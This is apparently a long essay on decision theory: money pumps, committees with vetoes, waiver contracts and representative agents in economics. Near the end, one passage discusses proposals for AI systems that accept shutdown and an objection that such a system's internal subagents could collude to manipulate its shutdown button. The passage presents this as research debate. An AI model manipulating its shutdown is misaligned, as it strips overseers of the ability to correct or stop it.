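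If they give up accountancy for music, there is a 10% chance that they will end up back in accountancy with the raise and a 90% chance that they will stay in music. This gamble has an average score of 9 for love and 1.1 for money. (Thornley's comment has 0.11 for money, a slip that doesn't change the conclusion.) The two extreme weightings disagree about whether to take it:

| Weight on love | Weight on money | Accountancy now | The gamble |
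|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 5.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 | 4.26 |

The person can therefore reasonably refuse the gamble, even though it pseudodominates keeping their current job. They would be giving up a well-paid career for a small chance of a slightly better-paid one, which is a bad bet by one of their weightings. If the chance of the raise were more than about 77%, both weightings would favor the gamble and they should take it.

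David and John can use the same test. Refusing to give up a pizza for a chance at a better one is a mistake only if both expect to gain from the gamble as a whole. If they agree on the odds, those are exactly the gambles that neither would veto.

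## When members disagree about the odds

*Why Subagents?* deals only with trades whose results are certain. It ends with the conjecture that, once chance comes in, a system nobody can exploit will still look like a committee whose members each have their own utility function and probabilities, and it calls this "a wide-open problem". We can settle much of this problem for an actual committee whose members disagree about the odds. The answer depends mostly on whether the members share what a bet pays or keep their own winnings.

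### Bets with a shared payoff

Suppose Ann and Bob share a purse, care only about how much it holds and value every dollar equally. Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80%, and Bob thinks it is 20%. They accept a bet only if both expect the purse to gain.

Let $X_k$ be the payoff of the $k$th bet they accept, which depends on the weather, and let $E_i$ be the average by member $i$'s probabilities. Every accepted bet has $E_i[X_k] > 0$ for both members, so

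$$E_i\Big[\sum_k X_k\Big]=\sum_k E_i[X_k]>0.$$

An average of negative numbers can't be positive, so the bets can't lose money in every state.

As with trades that don't involve chance, one member with a veto is enough to prevent a sure loss. Members don't have to value every dollar equally. If each new bet must raise every member's expected utility, given the bets already made, the purse can't end up smaller in every state.

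The same reasoning applies to a single person who, as in Bewley's theory, has a range of probabilities and accepts a bet only when every probability in the range favors it. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) explains that such a person bets more cautiously than someone with an exact probability, and so is at least as safe from a sure loss.

If one member's approval were enough to accept a bet, a bookmaker could take money from the purse for certain. Bob would expect to gain $5 from a bet that loses $15 if it rains and wins $10 if it doesn't. Ann would expect to gain $5 from a bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $15 if it doesn't. Together the bets lose $5 in any weather. In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) compare requiring a preference to hold under every probability with requiring it to hold under only one. The first rule gives transitive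 but incomplete preferences, while the second gives complete preferences that may not be transitive.

### A sure gain that the members veto

The veto rule can still miss a sure gain. Suppose someone offers Ann and Bob two bets, one after the other:

| Bet | If it rains | If it doesn't | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | −$5 | $10 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | $10 | −$5 |
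| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 | $5 | $5 |

Ann vetoes the first bet and Bob vetoes the second, so they miss $5 that they could have had in any weather.

Knowing about both offers doesn't help Ann and Bob. If they accepted bet A, Bob would expect $10 from bet A alone but only $5 from both bets, so he would veto bet B. Ann can predict this, so she vetoes bet A. David and John were stuck with their mushroom pizza for the same reason. Ann and Bob would accept the two bets as a package, but if the bets are offered separately, Bob has to commit in advance to accepting bet B.

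The bets come from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), which applies them to individuals with imprecise probabilities, such as a chance of rain between 10% and 80%. Someone with an exact probability accepts bet A if that probability is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%, so they always accept at least one. Elga thinks it is irrational to refuse both when you know that both will be offered and you will learn nothing in between. He finds no good rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities that forbids refusing both, and concludes that perfectly rational people have exact ones.

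Some philosophers accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. There is a saying that only a coward would turn down both sides of such a bet, and Elga cites Teddy Seidenfeld's reply that cowards may be rational. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the person never gets to choose between taking both bets and taking neither. The usual rule against choosing an option that is worse in every state therefore doesn't apply.

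Others reply that a suitable rule does exist. Maximin tells people to choose the option whose lowest expected value, across their range of probabilities, is highest. With a range from 20% to 80%, someone who already has bet A will accept bet B, because this replaces a lowest expected value of −$5 with a certain $5. Someone who refused bet A will refuse bet B. A person who foresees this before the first bet sees a choice between $5 and nothing, so they accept both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes this but notes that maximin sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information. Chandler proves that maximin works for any range if people are certain that they will remember their first choice, keep the same beliefs and choose rationally. More permissive rules, which allow any choice that is best at some probability in the range, still let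 people refuse both bets.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people without exact probabilities tend to bet on a whim and so can't predict their own second choice. This is a reasonable worry about individuals, but Ann and Bob have exact probabilities and can predict each other's votes. Their problem is that they would have to replace the veto rule with maximin, which maximizes the expected gain of whichever member expects less, and so would overrule Bob when he tries to veto bet B.

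A plan would also work if the members kept to it. Like Gustafsson, Elga thinks options that are no longer available shouldn't affect a choice, so he doubts that plans can bind someone who cares only about money. But if Ann and Bob agree to accept both bets and Bob then vetoes the second, Ann is left with a bet on which she expects to lose $5. So breaking the plan matters to her, even if it wouldn't matter to someone betting alone.

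Finally, the committee could bet at a single set of odds. At 50%, the average of Ann's and Bob's probabilities, each bet has an expected value of $2.50, so they would take both. A committee with more than two members should use the average of their probabilities rather than the midpoint of their range. Elga's errata credit Sarah Moss with showing that someone who bets by midpoints may behave unlike anyone with exact probabilities. Suppose three members each give a different candidate an 80% chance of winning an election and the other two candidates 10% each. Every candidate's midpoint is 45%, so a committee using midpoints would pay $4 for a ticket that pays $10 if a given candidate wins. Buying one for each candidate would cost $12 and return $10. The average probability for each candidate is a third, so a committee using averages would refuse all three tickets.

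### Bets that members hold privately

Now suppose that Ann and Bob have separate money. A bookmaker sells Ann a $7 ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and sells Bob a $7 ticket that pays $10 if it doesn't. Each thinks they have an 80% chance of winning, so each expects to gain $1. But only one ticket will pay, so together they spend $14 and get back $10, losing $4 whether or not it rains.

The proof that a committee can't be pumped compares each member's position before and after a trade. By their own probabilities, Ann and Bob are both better off, so no step violates the veto rule. The proof for shared bets doesn't apply either, because it adds up expected values that all use the same probabilities. Here Ann's probabilities apply only to her ticket and Bob's only to his. If the chance of rain is $p$, the tickets are worth

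$$(10p-7)+(10(1-p)-7)=-4$$

to the two of them, whatever $p$ is.

The middleman kept some of Alice and Bob's fruit, but both of them actually ended up with more of what they wanted. Here, either Ann or Bob has lost $7 once the weather is known. If the bookmaker comes back every day and it rains half the time, each of them loses $2 a day on average. They will stop only if they run out of money or change their minds about the weather.

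If Ann and Bob pool their money, they avoid the loss, because Bob expects Ann's ticket to lose $5 and would veto it. Agreeing to split all gains and losses equally has the same effect. But giving each member a veto over the other's bets isn't enough if they don't care about each other's money.

### Betting with each other first

Ann and Bob can also protect themselves by betting with each other. Suppose each has $100, and their utility is the logarithm of their money, so an extra dollar matters less the more they have. Both would still buy the bookmaker's tickets. But if they can first bet with each other at even odds, each will want to stake $60. Ann will then have $160 if it rains and $40 if it doesn't, and Bob will have the reverse.

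After this, Ann still thinks rain is likely, but she would have so much more money if it rained than if it didn't that she would pay only about $5 for a small additional ticket that pays $10 if it rains. Bob would likewise pay only about $5 for one that pays $10 if it doesn't rain, so neither will pay the bookmaker $7.

More generally, once the members have made every bet with each other that would help both, a bookmaker can't sell them tickets that both like but that lose them money overall in every state. If one could, the members could have divided their money the same way by betting with each other, and also kept the bookmaker's profit. That would have helped both of them, so they hadn't yet made every such bet.

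Ann and Bob therefore avoid a sure loss to outsiders by betting with each other first. But each started with a safe $100, and now one of them will end up with $40.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Ann and Bob both approve of their bet only because they disagree about the weather. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement shouldn't bind a group. Such agreement can also affect how a committee chooses its voting rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Each side expects to win, so they unanimously adopt a two-thirds rule.

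In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) distinguish such trades from those based on different tastes. If John likes pepperoni more than David does, neither of them is mistaken, but Ann and Bob can't both be right about the chance of rain. They propose that a trade should count as an improvement for everyone only if all traders prefer it and some shared belief would justify it for each of them. Ann and Bob's bet at even odds fails this test because it favors Ann only if the chance of rain is above 50% and Bob only if it is below 50%. The two bets that together win $5 for their purse pass the test, since any belief about the weather justifies taking both.

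Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler earlier proposed, in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, that a group respect unanimity only when its members hold identical beliefs about the events relevant to the choice. The group can then have a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, each a weighted combination of the members' own.

But members can agree on a probability while having different information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that this restricted principle can therefore require a group to follow a unanimous preference that every member would abandon if they pooled what they know. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. Ann learns privately that it isn't behind the first, and Bob that it isn't behind the second. Each now thinks there is a 50% chance that it is behind one of the first two doors, so they agree to spend $4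 of their shared money on a ticket that pays $10 if the prize is behind either of them. If they had talked first, they would have known that the prize was behind the third door and the ticket was worthless.

The proof for shared bets only shows that Ann and Bob can't lose in every state that at least one of them considers possible. They can still lose in every state that remains once they combine their information, so a committee should share its evidence before it votes.

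### When members give a range

Members who aren't sure of the odds are harder to exploit by betting with each one separately. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 80%, Bob thinks it is between 20% and 60%, and each buys a ticket only if it is a good bet at every probability in their range. Ann will pay at most $4 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and Bob will pay at most $4 for one that pays $10 if it doesn't. The bookmaker would collect at most $8 and pay out $10 whether or not it rains.

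This works because their ranges overlap. If both consider some probability $p$ possible, Ann will pay at most $10p$ dollars and Bob at most $10(1-p)$, so together they pay at most $10. If Ann's range were 60% to 80% and Bob's 20% to 40%, each would pay up to $6, and the bookmaker could make almost $2. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, cites similar results for markets. If total wealth is certain, avoiding all bets is efficient exactly when some set of probabilities is plausible to everyone.

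The same condition determines whether a group can combine its members' preferences into a single utility function and a set of probabilities. Suppose the group must rank one option at least as high as another whenever every member does, and the members' tastes are sufficiently different. Nakamura explains that the group can then give weight to everyone's tastes only if the members share at least one plausible set of probabilities. The condition is stricter when members consider some probabilities more plausible than others. Nakamura proves that they must then share a most plausible set, so even a small difference can force the group to ignore someone's tastes.

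Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that spurious agreement can arise even when members have the same range of probabilities. In their example, two politicians compare the status quo with a reform that will give one of them 30 units of utility and take 70 from the other. Which of them gains depends on events, and both think the chance of either result is between 20% and 80%. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain 10 units from the reform if their chance of benefiting were 80%. Yet the reform lowers their combined utility by 40 units whatever happens, just as the bookmaker's tickets always cost Ann and Bob $4.

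Kurata and Nakamura consider a principle under which the group can't rank one option at least as high as another if none of its members does. They prove that a group with a single utility function can follow this principle only by adopting one member's tastes, or by counting only the tastes of members who have the same exact probabilities.

A committee with a veto rule avoids this problem because it doesn't combine its members' preferences into one utility function. It can keep the status quo without ranking it at least as high as the reform. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) also lets the group have several utility functions, in a setting where the odds are known but members are unsure of their own tastes. For every way of choosing one utility function from each member, the same principle then requires the group's set to include some weighted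 sum of those functions, which doesn't require a dictator.

If members have the same tastes and disagree only about the odds, the group can combine their beliefs more easily. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes groups that use only weighted averages of their members' probabilities, and so add no uncertainty beyond the members' disagreement. But if a group leaves out the wrong averages, it can approve something that no member would endorse. Suppose a reform would give two politicians 30 units each in one event and cost them 70 each otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the event is at least 70% likely. One politician puts the chance between 60% and 80%, and the other between 20% and 30%. Neither would endorse the reform, but the group would approve it if it considered only 80%. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) rule this out by requiring the group to include some average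 of every pair of probabilities formed by taking one that each member considers plausible. One such pair is 60% and 30%, so the group must consider at least one probability in that range, where the reform is always a bad bet.

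## Contracts in which members give up vetoes

When David and John keep a mushroom pizza although both would rather have pepperoni, their vetoes leave them both worse off. Soares expects members in this position to bargain away some of their vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument that a committee with a certain pattern of gaps in its preferences can gain by filling them, and that members who can make contracts will therefore end up with preferences that fit a utility function.

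In the simplest contract, John agrees never to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees never to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The friends then have a complete ranking, which from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But they might not both gain, because one may have to give way much more often than the other.

### A contract with a lottery in it

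Suppose the friends will get one offer. There is a 1/4 chance that they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and a 3/4 chance that they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They can sign a contract before they learn which. If their pizza scores also measure how they feel about gambles, the possible contracts compare as follows:

| Contract | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
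|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Only John waives his veto | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Both waive | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John waives, and David waives with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David won't agree to a contract in which both waive their vetoes outright, because he would lose his anchovy pizza three times as often as John's waiver would get him one. They can instead draw a random number when they sign, so that David gives up his veto only a third of the time. The chance of anchovy is then $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac34$, the same as without a contract, but the 1/4 chance of mushroom becomes a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, which both friends prefer.

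This contract helps anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom, however they feel about anchovy. Other terms also benefit both friends, but only because of how strong their preferences are. If John waives his veto with certainty, he gains whenever David waives his with a probability above 1/6, and David gains whenever that probability is below 2/3.

The friends can do better if they have separate money and their utilities are dollar amounts. If both waive their vetoes outright and John pays David 75 cents for signing, each expects to gain 50 cents, compared with 25 cents from the lottery.

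### Why some contract always helps

A similar lottery can help any group with strongly incomplete preferences. Let B be the better of the two ranked options, A the worse, and C the option that has a gap with both. For the friends, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Let $p$ be the probability that the contract makes the group trade A for C, and $q$ the probability that it makes the group trade C for B. If both offers have some chance of arriving, the chance of ending with C rises continuously with $p$ and falls continuously with $q$.

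To find the right contract, start with both probabilities at 1 and compare the chance of C with what it was before:

1. If C has become less likely, keep $p$ at 1 and lower $q$. At $q = 0$ the group sometimes moves to C and never leaves it, so C is more likely than it was originally. Somewhere in between, its chance is exactly the original one.
2. If C has become more likely, keep $q$ at 1 and lower $p$ until the chance of C is back where it started.

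Either way, C is as likely as before, and some of the probability of A has moved to B. Every member therefore does at least as well, and at least one does better.

This reasoning assumes that the group makes no further trades. If many vegetarians are offering to trade sausage for mushroom, a contract that makes the friends give up mushroom could make them miss out on a sausage pizza. *Why Not Subagents?* proposes that members value each pizza by what it is likely to lead to. Those values change as time runs out or members learn more, so the contract may have to specify a policy for each situation instead of one fixed ranking.

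The other half of the argument is that a group with transitive preferences and no strong incompleteness has a utility function. Suppose such a group has no preference between X and Y or between Y and Z. Then it can't have a preference between X and Z, because that would be strong incompleteness. The options therefore fall into tiers, with no preferences within a tier and a preference between any two options from different tiers. Numbering the tiers in order of preference gives the utility function.

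The tiers also have a consistent order. Suppose the group prefers X to Y, and X′ is in the same tier as X. The group must have a preference between X′ and Y, since they are in different tiers. If it preferred Y to X′, then by transitivity it would also prefer X to X′, which is impossible within a tier. So it prefers X′ to Y, and the same reasoning applies to the other options in Y's tier.

A group that still has strongly incomplete preferences can thus improve on its contract, and *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that bargaining should stop only when no such preferences are left. The friends' lottery leaves none. If the draw lets David keep his veto, the friends still have a gap between anchovy and pepperoni, but both toppings rank above mushroom and below sausage, so they share a tier.

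A weighted sum of the members' utilities is more robust than tiers, which only work on a coarse menu. If we double David's scores and add John's, cheese gets 0, mushroom 4, anchovy and pepperoni 7 each, and sausage 12. The lottery contract maximizes the average of these scores. In general, if members agree on the odds and can use lotteries, any contract that they can't all improve on maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities.

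The weights depend on both the friends' tastes and the offers they expect. If they were three times as likely to start with mushroom as with anchovy, John would be the one to give up his veto, with probability 1/3, and the matching sum would double his scores instead. So the members' utilities alone don't determine the group's utility function.

### Writing a waiver that is safe to sign

A careless waiver can expose the group to the kind of loss that its vetoes prevented. Suppose David and John share their money, treat their pizza scores as dollar amounts, and have both given up their vetoes whatever the price. They start with a mushroom pizza, and a trader offers to replace it with anchovy for $1.90. David accepts because anchovy is worth $2 more to him, and John can't veto the trade. The trader then offers pepperoni for another $1.90. John accepts because pepperoni is worth $2 more to him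 than anchovy, and David can't veto the trade. They have paid $3.80 to go from mushroom to pepperoni, which is worth only $1 more to each of them.

The contract should therefore rank pizzas and money together. Under the weighted sum that counts David double, every dollar the friends spend lowers the total by 3. Swapping mushroom for anchovy raises it by 3, and swapping anchovy for pepperoni doesn't change it. They would pay at most $1 for the first swap and nothing for the second, so neither could end up worse off with pepperoni than with the original mushroom.

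The contract also has to bind the friends before the draw, because afterwards one of them will always want to cancel it. If David has to waive his veto, he expects 2.25 instead of the 2.5 he would get without a contract, and if he doesn't, John expects 1 instead of 1.25. The temptation to cancel is stronger once they know which pizza they have, because whoever then has to honor a waiver loses a dollar and gets nothing back. If each friend leaves a deposit of slightly more than a dollar with someone they trust, and forfeits it by breaking the contract, neither has a reason to break it.

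### When members don't agree on terms

The lottery can fail if David and John disagree about which offers are coming. Suppose David thinks the chance of starting with mushroom is only 10%, while John thinks it is 50%. If John is certain to waive his veto, David will agree to waive his own with a probability of at most 2/9, but John will insist on at least 1/2. Making John's waiver less likely lowers both limits in the same proportion, so no pair of probabilities is acceptable to both.

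*Why Not Subagents?* suggests that bets or insurance might rescue the argument, since people who disagree about the odds have more kinds of contract to choose from. If the friends have separate money, whoever gains from a swap can simply pay the other $1.50 to agree, as before. Both then want each swap when it arrives, so their beliefs no longer matter and they don't need to sign anything in advance. Contracts about vetoes are most useful to members who can't make such payments.

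Members who share the same beliefs may still fail to agree. David wants his waiver probability to be close to 1/6, while John wants it close to 2/3, and each may hold out too long. *Why Not Subagents?* accepts that if bargaining breaks down, a group could be left with a contract that every member wants to replace.

Private information makes this more likely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain who values the good more, no voluntary procedure without outside money can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values it more. David and John are partly protected from this problem, because exaggerating their feelings about anchovy can't make the 1/3 contract a bad deal for either of them. But they still need to know each other's rankings to agree on that contract, and they need to know how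 strongly each feels to find the more valuable deal with side payments.

Soares thinks capable members would overcome these obstacles because they want the gains. He grants that utility functions alone can't determine how members should divide the gains, and that members also need to know what the others consider fair. His prediction is reasonable for two friends deciding on a pizza, but less convincing for a large group whose members have much to hide and little time to negotiate.

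### Offers that never come

Irreversible choices raise another difficulty. One critic imagined John and David dying on a desert island, where a boat that can carry only one of them might arrive. The critic expected them to fight over it instead of making a contract. Wentworth replied that this group has two goals that exclude each other, not strongly incomplete preferences. There is no third option that would let a contract make both better off. A coin toss would still be better for both than a fight, but the loser would have little reason to respect the result.

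The critic also has a version with three outcomes. In the first two, David is dead and John is either free or in prison. In the third, David is alive and John is dead. The group prefers John free to John in prison but has a preferential gap between each of these and the third outcome, so its preferences are strongly incomplete. But to use the contract, the group would have to move from John's imprisonment to the outcome in which David is alive, and then to John's freedom. Nobody can offer those swaps, because the first would require bringing David back to life and the second would require bringing John back.

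Wentworth accepts that the argument weakens when a necessary trade has no chance of happening. Agreeing to accept an impossible offer changes nothing, so the group would be indifferent between filling the gap and leaving it. An observer could then describe the group with a utility function. If nobody ever offered the friends pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, their other decisions would fit a function that gives mushroom and anchovy the same score and pepperoni a higher one. But the function would no longer fit their decisions once someone made that offer.

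### Short-sighted traders with far-sighted contracts

*Why Not Subagents?* also acknowledges that its setup is odd, because members consider only the current offer when they trade but sign contracts entirely for the sake of later offers. The lottery example avoids this because the friends get only one offer, so John would refuse to give up mushroom for anchovy however far ahead he looked. With a longer series of offers, combining short-sighted trading with forward-looking contracts makes most sense if something else sets the members' preferences in advance. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that a designer, evolution or the training of an AI system might do this.

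Thornley argues that this weakens the case against gaps. An agent that looks ahead can avoid missed gains by following the Caprice Rule, which excludes plans that another available plan beats. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Only a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent would have a reason to fill the gaps. The dilemma is less serious for committees, because David may break a plan he made with John, even if both foresaw everything that would happen.

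Even the designer can't always prevent missed gains. In the earlier case from Thornley, there are two equally likely pumps. In one, choosing B leads to an improved A, and in the other, choosing A leads to an improved B, so the agent misses a gain half the time whatever it commits to. The continuity argument doesn't apply because the same commitment operates in both pumps, so shifting probability from A to improved A also shifts it from improved B to B.

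Wentworth suspects that small decision trees like these contain hidden assumptions that various trades have zero probability. He points out that the agent in Thornley's examples never actively wants to keep its gaps and is at best indifferent to filling them. He expects such cases to matter much less in a larger world with many more possible trades.

This answers the island case better than the case of the two pumps, which depends on an exact balance between two offers that can both happen. A richer world would usually upset that balance, and then some commitment would make missed gains rarer. But that doesn't necessarily make the commitment worthwhile. Suppose an agent with complete preferences has A and can swap it for something worth $10 less. After the swap, the agent has a 60% chance of getting something worth $1 more than A and a 40% chance of being left with the worse item. An agent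 that keeps A misses a gain 60% of the time. One that always swaps ends up worse off only 40% of the time, but loses $3.40 on average. Thornley uses a case like this to argue that the contract argument is more about the value of commitments to short-sighted agents than about gaps.

The dispute matters to Thornley's proposal for AI systems that accept shutdown, because the proposal relies on gaps in the systems' preferences. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth pictures such a system as two members. One always wants people to press the shutdown button, and the other never does. Each also cares how well things go when it gets its way. The members could therefore agree to cause a shutdown when the first has most to gain and prevent it when the second does. The system would then manipulate the button, which the proposal is supposed to prevent.

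Petersen replies that an agent with incomplete preferences need not be a group, and asks for an example of a commitment that such an agent would strictly prefer to following his planning rule. Another participant suspects that an agent following this rule avoids missed gains only by making the same deals internally. Petersen's proof that some choices always stay open counts against a complete merger, but it doesn't show that the particular preference gaps needed for shutdown will survive. Thornley concedes that an agent may have no reason to protect its gaps, because if it later comes to prefer one of two options it now leaves unranked, its choices will still be acceptable by its present standards.

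In a later comment, Thornley admits to bias but judges that the controversy over coherence arguments has mostly been settled in favor of the view that agents can avoid dominated strategies without a utility function. The friends' contract is compatible with that view, because David and John could gain from the contract even if a single agent with the same gaps could do equally well by planning.

### If markets have gaps, why isn't someone rich?

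*Why Not Subagents?* ends by asking economists, "if there's no representative agent, then why aren't you rich yet?" Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent, meaning a single imagined consumer whose choices would match the market's totals. But filling the gaps in the market's preferences should make everyone better off, so a broker could arrange the contract and keep part of the gain. For example, if homeowners keep vetoing each other's building projects, a broker could offer them a contract in which each gives up a veto with a carefully chosen probability, so that everyone expects to gain even after paying a fee.

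David and John would gain $1 in total from waivers with side payments, so a broker could charge them at most $1. If finding the friends, learning their tastes and enforcing the deal costs more than that, the gap will remain because no broker can profit from closing it. Even a firm that found many such deals might have to spend most of its revenue on the skilled people who design them. The absence of rich brokers is therefore evidence that the remaining gains are smaller than the cost of collecting them, which is a weaker claim than that the market has no gaps.

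The challenge is also wrong to assume that a market without a representative agent must be missing gains. Alice and Bob could finish trading apples for loaves with very different shares, and in each case no further trade would have helped them both, so a broker could not have profited by arranging one. Yet the richer of the two would have had more influence on how the pair responded to later offers, so the same tastes and the same total stock of food could produce different decisions. Economists who deny that a market acts like one consumer often mean that its decisions depend on the distribution of wealth in this way, which doesn't imply that anyone is overlooking a profit.

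## Whether a market behaves like one consumer

Wentworth came to this subject through financial markets. He told AXRP that he expected a market nobody can money-pump to have a utility function, and he looked for one until he came across what economists call the non-existence of a representative agent. A representative agent is a single consumer who would make the same choices as the whole market. Economists have proved quite different results depending on whether this consumer must match the market under every distribution of wealth, have the same kind of preferences as the market's members, or match the market in only one equilibrium.

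Wentworth needs the slightly different claim that no utility function over a market's total holdings explains the trades it accepts. A market with two traders is enough to show this.

### The same shares at two prices

In the interview, Wentworth describes a market whose traders together own 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. They might then be willing to trade two shares of one stock for one of the other, or only one for one, depending on the earlier trades. If those trades enriched people who like Apple, Apple's price will be higher relative to Google's. He says a numerical example would be messy, but a fairly clean one exists.

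Suppose Alice and Bob are the whole market. With $a$ Apple shares and $g$ Google shares, Alice's utility is $2\ln a+\ln g$ and Bob's is $\ln a+2\ln g$, so Alice cares more about Apple and Bob more about Google. They could own 150 shares of each company in either of these ways:

| Wealth | Alice's Apple | Alice's Google | Bob's Apple | Bob's Google | Price of a Google share in Apple shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
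| Equal | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Bob twice as rich | 75 | 30 | 75 | 120 | 1.25 |

In both cases, Alice and Bob agree on what a Google share is worth, so they have no reason to trade with each other. Suppose an outsider offers them six Apple shares for five Google shares, or 1.2 Apple shares per Google share. If their wealth is equal, Bob accepts, because a Google share is worth only one Apple share to him. If Bob is twice as rich as Alice, they both refuse, because a Google share is worth 1.25 Apple shares to them.

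In both cases, the offer would change their totals from 150 Apple and 150 Google to 156 Apple and 145 Google. No utility function over totals can explain both choices, because it would have to rank the new totals higher to explain why they accept and no higher to explain why they refuse. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state of the market, because an outsider who sees only the totals can't observe it. It can depend on the order and terms of earlier trades, as it did when Alice and Bob exchanged apples for loaves.

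An outsider who also knows the current price can predict how the market will respond to small offers, since it accepts those that beat the price, but not how it will respond to large ones. Soares illustrates this in a dialogue based on his discussions with Wentworth, but he inverts a derivative and so gives each trader the proportions the other should hold.

To correct the example, let Alice and Bob have the same utilities as before, but with peppers and mushrooms replacing Apple and Google shares, respectively. Suppose a mushroom costs three peppers. With $p$ peppers and $m$ mushrooms, Alice gets $2/p$ from one more pepper and $1/m$ from one more mushroom. She stops trading when she has six peppers per mushroom, because one more mushroom is then worth three times as much to her as one more pepper. Bob stops at 1.5 peppers per mushroom.

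An outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade would increase her peppers by half and halve her mushrooms. She accepts because her utility would change by $2\ln 1.5-\ln 2\approx 0.12$. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, the trade would triple his peppers and halve his mushrooms. He refuses because his utility would change by $\ln 3-2\ln 2\approx -0.29$. Alice would accept any offer above about 49,700 peppers, while Bob would want more than 90,000. Yet either would sell a single mushroom for six peppers, the same rate as the large offer.

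### One consumer for every distribution of wealth

The economist William Gorman asked in 1953 when a market's purchases depend only on prices and total income, however people divide that income. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace one version of the answer back to Antonelli in 1886. Moving a dollar from one person to another must leave total purchases unchanged, so everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way, whether they are rich or poor. If $x_i$ is what person $i$ buys at prices $p$ with income $y_i$, then

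$$x_i(p,y_i)=a_i(p)+b(p)\,y_i .$$

People's tastes can differ through $a_i(p)$, but $b(p)$, the goods that an extra dollar buys, must be the same for everyone. Total demand is then $\sum_i a_i(p)+b(p)\sum_i y_i$, which depends on individual incomes only through their sum. A single consumer who maximizes utility could have made the same purchases.

Alice and Bob don't meet Gorman's condition. Alice puts two-thirds of every dollar into Apple and Bob only one-third, so moving $3 from Bob to Alice raises their combined spending on Apple by $1. People meet the condition if they all have the same preferences and buy goods in the same proportions at every income. They also meet it if an extra dollar always has the same value to each of them, provided nobody is too poor. Money worked this way in Smith and Foley's special case, where the order of trades affected only who ended up with the money. Chiappori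 and Ekeland report that data on household spending strongly contradict the condition.

Economists can relax the condition by letting the imagined consumer's income differ from the average. In one common model, the share of its budget that a household spends on each good depends on the logarithm of its income. The imagined consumer then has an income $\tilde y$ given by

$$\ln\tilde y=\frac{\sum_i y_i\ln y_i}{\sum_i y_i}.$$

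Two households with incomes of $10 and $30 would together divide their spending among goods as one household with an income of about $22.80 would, although their average income is $20. Rich households no longer have to spend an extra dollar the way poor ones do, but all households still need nearly the same tastes.

Tastes can differ more if income shares are fixed. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, study people who each buy goods in the same proportions at every income, though these proportions may differ from person to person. Together they always act like a single consumer, whose preferences depend on how income is divided among them. If Alice and Bob keep their present tastes, this consumer spends half its income on Apple when their incomes are equal, and 60% when Alice has 80% of the income.

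So there is one such consumer for each distribution of income, but usually no single consumer works for all distributions, and Sandomirskiy and Ushchev conclude that Gorman's representative "almost never exists". Even their weaker version, which holds the distribution fixed, doesn't fit a stock market well, because traders' wealth consists of the shares they own, so a change in prices also changes how much of the total wealth each trader has.

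### One consumer of the same kind

Economists who model a whole economy often assume more than Gorman did about the form of the representative's preferences. They might give it the same type of utility function as real people, with some typical level of patience or caution. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when this is legitimate. Let $V(x_i,a_i)$ be the utility that person $i$ gets from goods $x_i$, where $a_i$ is a trait such as patience. The representative must have some trait $\bar a$ such that, for every way of allocating the goods,

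$$\sum_i\lambda_i V(x_i,a_i)=V\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i x_i,\ \bar a\Big),$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and at least two are positive. They prove that this is possible only if $V(x,a)=c\cdot x+h(a)$ for the representative and everyone with a positive weight. Each extra unit of a good must always be worth the same amount, and everyone must agree on that amount. People like that would have no reason to trade with each other.

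Identical people fail the test too, if each additional good matters less to them the more they have. Suppose two people each have utility equal to the square root of the number of apples they own. If they have two apples each, their average utility is about 1.41. If one of them has all four, their average utility is 1, although the average number of apples is the same.

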